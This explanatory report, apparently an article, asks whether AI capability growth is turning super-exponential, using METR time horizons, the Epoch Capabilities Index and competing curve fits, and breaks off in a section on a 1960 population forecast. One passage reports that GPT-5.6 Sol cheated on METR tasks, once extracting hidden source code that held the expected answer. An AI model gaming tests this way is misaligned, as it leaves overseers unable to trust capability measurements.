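# Will AI progress become super-exponential in the next few years? Trend breaks and the limits of extrapolation

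## What would it mean for AI progress to be super-exponential?

Super-exponential growth is growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Several measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do have risen roughly exponentially for years, with each doubling taking about as long as the last. Some forecasters now expect the doubling times to shorten, while others expect them to stay the same or lengthen. These assumptions lead to similar predictions over six months, but over three years the predictions can differ by a factor of several thousand.

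### The shapes of growth

The shapes are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic chart, where each doubling takes up the same height, so 1, 2, 4 and 8 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth from a starting value $H_0$ with doubling time $T$ follows $H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$. On this chart it is a straight line, which is steeper when $T$ is shorter, while super-exponential growth bends upwards.

An S-curve (also called a sigmoid or logistic curve) grows almost exponentially at first and then slows towards a ceiling, so on a log scale its line starts straight and then flattens. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that it is nearly impossible to predict, from data that show no levelling yet, whether or when a curve will plateau.

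Hyperbolic growth is the extreme case of super-exponential growth. Its formula reaches infinity at a finite date, where the line on the chart turns vertical. Some super-exponential curves never do this because their doubling times shrink too slowly. Suppose that successive doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 4, then 3 (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on). Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time, 12 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), grows without limit, so the curve stays finite at every date.

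### When the doublings add up to a finite date

In the simplest model every doubling takes a fixed fraction $d$ of the time of the one before. The first takes $T$, the second $dT$, the third $d^2T$, and the first $n$ doublings together take

$$S_n = T(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{n-1}).$$

If we multiply both sides by $d$ and subtract the result from the original equation, we get $S_n(1-d) = T(1-d^n)$. If $d$ is below 1, $d^n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the total time approaches $T/(1-d)$, and infinitely many doublings fit within that finite time.

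If the first doubling takes $T$ = 4 months and each later one takes $d$ = 0.9 times as long as the one before, the doublings last 4, 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, and so on, and their total length approaches 4/0.1 = 40 months. The tenth doubling ends after 26 months, the twentieth after 35 and the thirtieth after 38. The hyperbola $H(t) = H_0(1 - t/40)^{-6.6}$ passes through all these points, where $\ln 2/\ln(1/d)$ is about 6.6.

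A plain exponential that also starts with a four-month doubling time grows by a factor of 8 in the first year. The curve with shrinking doubling times grows by a factor of about 10, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. After two years the factors are 64 and 415, and after three they are 512 and 3.8 million. The result is also sensitive to $d$. The limit is 80 months if $d$ is 0.95 and 20 months if it is 0.8.

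No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic formula must fail before the date when it reaches infinity. It can still describe growth until it fails.

### A jump, a trend break and a rising growth rate

Three different events can look like "AI is speeding up" when they begin. In a one-off jump, the level rises suddenly and then growth resumes at its old rate. In a trend break, the growth rate moves up or down to a new steady value. In super-exponential growth, the growth rate keeps rising. The table starts each series at 1 and gives a reading every four months.

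| Month | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| One-off jump (one extra doubling before month 12) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Trend break (doubling time falls from 4 months to 2 at month 8) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Rising growth rate ($d$ = 0.9) | 1 | 2 | 4.3 | 10.4 | 29 | 96 | 415 | 2,754 |
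| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 14 | 24 | 39 | 56 |

At month 12 the jump and the trend break are both at 16, and an observer with only the first four readings could not tell them apart. At the next reading, the jump is at 32 and the trend break is at 64. On a logarithmic chart, the jump is a step between two parallel lines, and the trend break is a kink. The rising growth rate is harder to notice early, since at month 12 it is still closer to the steady series than to either of the others. It stays below the trend break from month 12 to month 28, but it climbs faster over the last two intervals of the table and is ahead by month 32, at about 40,000 against 16,384.

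Kwa and colleagues suggest that one possible reason AI systems seemed to improve faster from 2024 on is agency training, which is further training that rewards a model for completing long chains of actions. They think this training is more likely than not to raise the growth rate. But they allow that the gains of 2024 and 2025 could be a one-time boost from the easiest improvements, in which case growth would slow once those run out.

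For long forecasts, a change in the rate of progress matters far more than a change in its level. Kwa and colleagues quantify this using the time horizon, which is roughly the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. OpenAI's o1 model had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month, or 167 hours, would take about eight more doublings. At one doubling every 218 days, that would happen 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were only half as long, it would happen 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years.

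A test for trend breaks can mistake gradual acceleration for a sudden break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) fits two straight segments to a capability trend, estimates where they meet, and compares their slopes. A model with a single kink can't represent a slope that keeps rising, so the method would report a smooth upward bend as a trend break too. Even on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported acceleration 38% of the time on average.

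### METR's time horizon

The time horizon comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley. Its current suite has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering and related research, that take people from seconds to about 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies much faster.

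METR first measures how long people take to complete each task. It recruits professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who know the field but not the particular project. Typically about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have too few valid timings, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR scores each run as a pass or a failure.

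Success falls as tasks get longer, and METR's original method fits a curve to that fall for each system separately:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success drops with task length. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which $p$ is 0.8, which is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the gap is fivefold, a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would pass 80% of two-hour tasks, about 88% of one-hour tasks and about 12% of hundred-hour tasks.

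Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so they are not independent. METR noted in January 2026 that progress on tasks a system rarely solves can flatten the curve and lower the system's 80% horizon. A claim about "the horizon" therefore has to include the success rate.

METR uses release dates only at the end, when it plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date. Nguyen and Fithian stress that the horizon estimates make no use of dates, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding, not an assumption of the method. Projections, however, do assume an exponential trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents, extends a straight line through the logarithms until it reaches a human workday (8 hours), workweek (40), workmonth (167) and workyear (2,000). A workyear is 250 times as long as a workday, which is about eight doublings.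 These take 32 months at a constant four months each, or 23 months if the first takes four months and $d$ = 0.9.

A horizon of ten hours means that an AI system can do work that takes a person ten hours, at the stated success rate. The system itself usually finishes far faster. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that the measure puts very different tasks in the same unit, human time, but also that a program can score every task in the original suite, and training by reward works best on such tasks. Horizons can be very different for other kinds of work. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to operate a computer by sight.

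### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, takes a broader sample. Most AI tests, or benchmarks, are useful for a short time only: at first every model fails, and a year or two later every good model scores near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) stitches many such tests into one scale. Ho and colleagues, who describe the method, model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

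$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The fit estimates all these numbers together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link them through shared benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or how long tasks take humans.

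Only differences in $C$ affect the scores, so the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum. In theory, going from 100 to 110 is as large an improvement as going from 140 to 150, but this assumes that the same S-shaped function, stretched and shifted, fits every benchmark.

Both measures are imprecise for any single model and more reliable for trends across many models. METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which spans three and a half doublings. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the same model at 149.9 on the ECI, with a range from 146.6 to 152.6.

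### Why the verdict depends on the scale

A chart of the ECI tends to show a fairly straight line, and a chart of the time horizon on an ordinary axis shows a curve shooting upwards. The two can be the same progress. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's horizons and found that

$$\text{time horizon} \approx e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

fits well, accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Under this formula, capability that climbs steadily by 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 every year. That is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 4 months (the paper's main text says about 5, but its own footnote computes 4). On the published index, Epoch AI's rule of thumb at launch was that 5 points went with one doubling of the horizon. A steady 15 points a year would then mean three doublings a year.

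Under that rule, any sustained acceleration in the ECI, even a gentle one, means super-exponential growth in the horizon. Suppose the index gains 15 points in one year, 20 in the next and 25 in the third. The horizon would grow by a factor of 8 in the first year, 16 in the second and 32 in the third.

Terms like "exponential" and "super-exponential" do not apply to the ECI, because a doubling time needs a true zero and the ECI has none. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and 2.65 in the units of the original paper, and doubling either number has no meaning. We can still ask whether the ECI's slope is steady, has changed once or keeps changing. Anyone who claims that progress is super-exponential has to specify a quantity with a true zero, such as the time horizon.

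The conversion between human time and difficulty isn't fixed either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's chart. If ability improved steadily, the horizon would grow quickly through the easier range and would seem to accelerate for a while. Nobody knows the shape of the conversion for tasks longer than those in the current suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for it to stay close to linear.

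A super-exponential horizon could have two different causes. Ability itself might improve faster and faster, for instance because AI systems take over AI research, in which case the ECI should steepen too. Or ability might improve at a steady pace while each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the last. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, written to support a scenario of very rapid AI progress, suggests this second possibility, saying that going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less progress than going from one hour to two. If that is right, the horizon could grow super-exponentially while the ECI keeps rising in a straight line.

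The practical question is whether, over the next one to three years, a given measure of AI progress will keep growing exponentially, have another trend break, grow at a rate that keeps rising, or start to slow as in an S-curve. One of the researchers who developed the horizon measure, writing for METR, finds it plausible that growth in the horizon will eventually become super-exponential, but says there is little data on how strongly. In the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, changing only how strongly super-exponential the growth is moves the predicted arrival of AI that can replace a company's human coders from 2028 to 2050.

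## How fast have the measured curves grown, and can the data show their shape?

AI capability has grown faster since 2024 than it did before, both on METR's time horizon and on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It is much harder to tell whether the growth rate has kept rising since then. A steady exponential and a mildly super-exponential curve both fit the recent measurements, because the two curves have barely separated and the newest measurements are the least precise.

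### The measurements so far

Most of the horizons in the table date from January 2026, when METR (2026) released its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, and the last column gives Epoch AI's ECI scores.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | 125.8 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3–10 min | |
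| o1 | December 2024 | 39 min (older suite) | | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32–106 min | |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74–201 min | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117–480 min | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170–729 min | 149.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5–66 h | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 8.5–55 h | |
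| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | | | 167 |

All the horizons down to Claude Opus 4.5 predate METR's correction of 3 March 2026. (The figure of 4 hours 49 minutes given earlier for that model came from the older suite.) METR (2026) explained later that month that an unneeded penalty in the fitting procedure had made every model's success curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The error therefore exaggerated growth, and removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

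The ECI frontier rose by about 41 points between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI fitted two straight line segments that meet in April 2024 and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after that date, at roughly 15 points a year compared with 8 before. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI puts the slope since September 2024 at 14 points a year. That looks like one upward trend break followed by steady growth. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the slope since 2024 corresponds to the horizon doubling about every four months.

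The ECI has risen slightly faster in its most recent stretch, gaining 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 a year. But Claude Opus 4.5's score has a margin of error of about three points either way, and an error of that size in the score of either GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra would change the yearly rate by almost three points.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon. On the institute's own cybersecurity tasks, the newest models exceeded the earlier trend. The agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 4.2-month figure uses METR's data and all three organisations rely heavily on well-defined tasks that a computer can score.

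### How the starting date changes the doubling time

METR calculates the doubling time for three different periods, and the answer more than halves between the longest and the shortest.

| Models released since | Older suite, 170 tasks | Current suite, 228 tasks | Growth per year on the current suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
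| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The 197-day figure combines new estimates with older ones for models before GPT-4. The post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* projects that AI systems will reach a horizon of one working month by the end of 2027 if the pace since 2024 continues, or two years later at the pace since 2019.

We can see the same effect when we compare just two models at a time. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 91-fold, which is 6.5 doublings in 32 months, or one every 5.0 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled every 3.7 months, which suggests acceleration. But if we start instead from o3, released only seven weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time is 5.2 months, which shows no acceleration.

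The estimated doubling time also depends on the end point. It rises from 3.7 months to 6.0 if Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon was at the bottom of its interval, and falls to 2.5 if the horizon was at the top. It would be 4.3 months if the March correction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged.

The starting date matters so much because growth since 2023 has been uneven. The horizon barely moved in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then rose twelvefold in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A steady exponential from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 would pass through 25 minutes in May 2024, but the upper end of GPT-4o's interval is only 10 minutes. So the growth rate did rise during 2024, and the doubling time measured from 2024 is especially short because the period starts near the end of a flat stretch.

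Part of that rise may come from the human-time scale. Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch on it from 2 to 30 minutes, which models crossed between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was already in that range in 2023 and its successors stayed there for more than a year.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. When METR changed task suites, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth. Estimates for individual models fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

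Errors in the human completion times affect the slope less. If every recorded time were double the true one, every horizon would also be doubled, but the doubling time would not change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

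An error that grows with task length could still change the curve's shape. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and the public data can't rule this out. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the horizon would have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

### The measurement ceiling

If growth is super-exponential, the clearest evidence should come from the newest models, where exponential and super-exponential curves differ most. But METR's task suite measures these models least reliably. Since May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

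To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that are too hard for the model as well as tasks it can do. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on five of those and uses estimates for the rest. When a model passes many of the longest tasks, METR has little data on where its success rate falls, so the upper end of the interval rises sharply.

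Claude Opus 4.6 shows how fragile the estimates become. In Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's Joel Becker says that adding or removing a single task could have moved its estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. METR's analysis in March tried several other reasonable changes:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 h |
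| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Use only tasks that METR has not published | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |

Better results on short tasks can lower the horizon. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon shorter. The estimate drops when only unpublished tasks are counted, almost entirely because this excludes a handful of published research-engineering tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. The noise adjustment lowers the estimate because the longest recorded times are likely to include overestimates, though METR stresses that this adjustment is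 very uncertain. All of these values lie inside the original interval.

Such choices can create or remove an apparent acceleration. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours was twice that of GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. On the unpublished tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be about a fifth longer than GPT-5.2's, assuming that GPT-5.2's stays near six hours. METR found that leaving out the published tasks changed most other models' horizons by only 5 to 10%.

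The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, from 8.5 to 55 hours, covers 2.7 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 11 months of progress.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

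| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave them out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count them as successes | over 270 h | |

Compared with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, the lowest value would mean that the horizon had stopped growing, the middle one that it had been doubling in less than two months, and the highest that it had been doubling every month. METR considers none of them robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, so the result is not an independent test of that trend.

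A main contributor to the original horizon paper warned in January that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026). Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers have several weeks to spare.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, presents evidence from public models that these capabilities are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, states that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities have continued to grow exponentially, but models are weaker where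 a task calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Exponential growth may therefore hold only for work that is easy to check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of tasks AI can do inside the laboratories is growing more slowly.

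### Testing an exponential against other curves

A simple way to test for super-exponential growth is to add one term to the exponential:

$$\log_2 H(t) = a + bt + ct^2.$$

If $c$ is zero, this is an ordinary exponential with doubling time $1/b$. If $c$ is positive, the growth rate $b + 2ct$ keeps rising and the doubling time shrinks. Adding the extra term can never worsen the best fit, because setting $c$ to zero gives back the exponential, so a closer fit to existing data is weak evidence of super-exponential growth. A better test is whether the curve predicts points that the analyst left out of the fit, or the results of later models.

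With noisy data, even a large change in the growth rate is hard to see. If the rate rose steadily over two years, so that the doubling time fell from five months to three, the horizon at the midpoint would be only 0.4 doublings, or 24%, below a straight line between the first and last points. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5's interval runs from about half its estimate to more than twice that estimate. Averaging over many models reduces the noise, but by less than it would if their errors were independent, since all of them attempt the same tasks and many are closely related.

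METR compared an exponential curve with a linear and a hyperbolic one in its March 2025 paper, and the exponential fitted much better. The comparison covered only models released up to that month, so it provides little evidence about whether the doubling time has shrunk since.

A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, used the data from METR's current suite up to GPT-5.2. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, and then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to an exponential horizon. The other shapes were a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four predicted left-out data about equally well, but their forecasts were far apart:

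| Growth of ability | One-month horizon (95% range) | 125-year horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic (super-exponential) | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
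| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

The power law could bend upwards or downwards, and the fitted curve bent upwards. Another fit used a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The data had almost no effect on that date, so the estimate reproduced the starting assumption.

In the discussion of the post, someone from METR noted that METR's data go back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole period best. The author then refitted the curves to all the data. The four shapes still scored about the same, but including the older models added a visible kink that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

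A kink in the curve suggests a trend break rather than a rising growth rate. Korenblit, a data science student, reworked the same data and fitted a line with one break, in early 2024, after which the slope was more than seven times as steep. When he combined this model with a straight line, weighting each by how well it predicted, the broken line got 64% of the weight. He called this "a lean, not a clear win", which seems right. The measurements after the break are too few and too noisy to distinguish a curve with one break in 2024 from one that has been bending upwards since then, and the two give different forecasts.

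The four-curve analysis also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model gives 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. This twentyfold disagreement about the level has little bearing on the shape of the curve, and the four-curve analysis estimates that it changes forecasts by no more than about a year.

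*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) instead tries to build a general detector of acceleration. Orban looks for a positive third derivative of capability, which he calls a jolt and which means that acceleration is itself increasing.

This criterion, a positive third derivative, does not distinguish super-exponential growth from slower growth. An ordinary exponential $C = e^{kt}$ meets it, because its third derivative, $k^3e^{kt}$, is always positive. Even $C = t^3$ meets it, although each of its doublings takes longer than the last. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative is not enough to make doubling times shrink. The test should be whether the relative growth rate, $C'/C$, rises.

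One of the ratios in his paper could be turned into a suitable test:

$$J_N = \frac{C'''\,C}{C'\,C''}.$$

It equals 1 for every exponential, 1/3 for $t^3$, and about 1.3 for the hyperbola in the previous section, which has an exponent of 6.6. But third derivatives are very sensitive to noise. With evenly spaced readings, the third difference is $x_3 - 3x_2 + 3x_1 - x_0$. If each reading has an independent error of the same size, the third difference has an error about 4.5 times as large.

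Orban tested his detector only on simulated data. It found 95% of the jolts with a 5% false alarm rate when noise was low, and 85% with a 15% false alarm rate when noise was high. If a series is thought to have a 5% chance of containing a jolt, a detection in high noise raises that chance only to 23%. Orban leaves tests on real benchmarks to future work, so his paper gives no evidence about whether AI progress is accelerating.

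### Had the S-curve already turned?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that growth may soon level off. In its original paper, METR said that an S-curve fitted to the horizons would not reach its inflection point, where growth in minutes per month is fastest, until far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

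Ge and colleagues' S-curves had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The difference comes largely from how each curve was fitted. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, while METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Missing a 170-minute horizon by 20% adds about 1,800 times as much to the squared error in minutes as missing a 4-minute horizon by 20%, so the shape of the S-curve depends mostly on a few recent models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them.

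The paper gives no number for the ceiling, but we can estimate it. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Models from around June 2025 had horizons of roughly 100 minutes in the data that Ge and colleagues used, so the ceiling is about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

Later models have gone well past that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same older suite, but its interval extended down to 110 minutes, so it didn't rule out the ceiling. Newer measurements use the current suite, which gives higher values for some models. GPT-5's value rose the most, by 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about five hours. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview starts above that, at 8.5 hours. The simple S-curve has therefore failed, even allowing for the change of suite and the wide intervals.

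Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI's basic abilities and one for reasoning, which companies train by rewarding the AI for working through a problem before it answers. The curves have inflection points in November 2024 and June 2026, respectively. On this account, the horizon seemed to grow exponentially because reasoning began improving rapidly just as the gains from larger models and more data ran out, and progress will level off without another breakthrough.

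To support this, they prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look roughly exponential for a long time before it flattens. In the simplified version that they analyse, however, the growth rate only ever falls. After the first inflection, the logarithm of capability is approximately

$$-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2,$$

where $x$ is time, $k$ the number of technologies and $\alpha$ the gap between their inflection points. Its slope is $k - x/\alpha$, which shrinks as time passes. The simplified version therefore cannot produce the speed-up of 2024. The version that they fitted can, because there reasoning multiplies the base ability by a factor that starts at one and then grows.

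The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar forecasts until July 2026, so earlier data could hardly be used to tell which is right. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update shows continued exponential growth, which is evidence against an imminent plateau, at least on tasks that are easy to check. Ge and colleagues regard continued exponential growth as plausible. They wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are, and never claimed to have shown that a plateau was coming. Their own simpler curve supports that warning, since it too fitted past data very closely but failed within months.

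### Hilton's case against a super-exponential fit

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued in a post after GPT-5's release that it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a super-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. He objects to extrapolating the rate at which the trend has steepened so far. He still thinks the horizon will fairly likely grow super-exponentially at some point, once AI speeds up AI research, and he accepts that growth in the near future may be faster than in the recent past.

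He mainly argues that the recent steepening has an obvious temporary cause. The newest models in METR's data were reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for successful attempts. Companies could increase the computing power for this training very quickly because they started from little. Once this training takes up a large share of the total cost, it can grow only as fast as the total. Another technique might then produce another burst, but we can't infer from the size of this one how often new ones will come. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* makes a similar argument and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

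Hilton adds a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. If a task is twice as long, a model gets feedback half as often for the same amount of work, so training for twice the horizon should take about twice the computing power. Computing power and the efficiency of training methods have both grown exponentially, so the horizon should too. He also thought AI was not yet contributing enough to AI research to affect METR's chart.

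One of the forecasters behind AI 2027 replied that he mostly agreed about the historical data, which he thinks hardly favour either curve. His group gives weight to super-exponential growth for conceptual reasons, mainly the idea that very long tasks need few skills beyond those needed for long ones. Hilton doubts this argument, which a later section examines. So they disagree mostly about what to expect before looking at the data.

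Hilton also suggested forecasting by extending an exponential fitted to a period as long as the forecast. A one-year forecast would use the last year of data, and a five-year forecast would use the last five. We can check this rule against the models that followed. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, when the doubling time since 2024 was about four months.

| | February 2026 | April 2026 |
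|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 10 h | 14 h |
| Super-exponential, first doubling 4 months, $d$ = 0.9 | 10 h | 15.5 h |
| Measured | 12 h (5–66 h) | at least 16 h (8.5–55 h) |

Hilton's rule and the super-exponential curve both did equally well, so the results don't support his critics over him, and they don't rule out a growth rate that is rising at this pace. He expected growth to slow, but the ECI shows no slowdown up to September 2026.

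In a later post, Hilton raised evidence that might count against his view. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had described AI solving mathematics problems that take a person about five seconds, then a minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes, with a tenfold increase each year. The last step was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. On that trend, Brown expected AI to solve problems of about 15 hours a year later and a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, perhaps in 2028, but by his account it happened much sooner.

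Hilton says that if a careful study confirmed that the horizon in mathematics had grown super-exponentially, it would be substantial evidence against one step in his argument. He had assumed that the length of a task for an AI system, measured by how much work it does for each piece of feedback, keeps pace with the time the task takes a person. The two might diverge if some problems are much easier for AI than for people.

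Replies to the post gave reasons for doubt, including that a version of the ECI that uses only mathematics tests shows no clear acceleration, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton answered that the ECI might track the AI system's own kind of task length. The ECI could then rise steadily while the time the tasks take humans grew super-exponentially.

Another commenter argued that Brown's dates are wrong because they mix different success rates. At a fixed success rate of about 83%, AI systems reached the one-minute problems in September 2024 and the 100-minute problems in July 2025, so the horizon doubled every month and a half. At that pace, it would pass 1,000 hours by September 2026 without any acceleration. On this account, Brown was surprised because he underestimated how fast the exponential growth already was.

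We also can't measure a 50% horizon from one solved Millennium Prize Problem. We hear about the open problems that AI solves, and these may suit AI unusually well. To measure the horizon, we would need to know how many similar problems the same system tried and failed to solve, and how much computing power it used on each.

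## What do past trend breaks teach about extrapolation?

A hyperbolic curve can fit 2,000 years of data and still fail soon after it is published. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted such a curve to world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Because they named a date and population is much easier to measure than AI capability, this is the clearest test we have of a hyperbolic forecast.

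### The population forecast of 1960

In most species, crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population solves its problems better and grows at a higher rate. They assumed that the population $N$ follows

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = aN^{1+1/k}.$$

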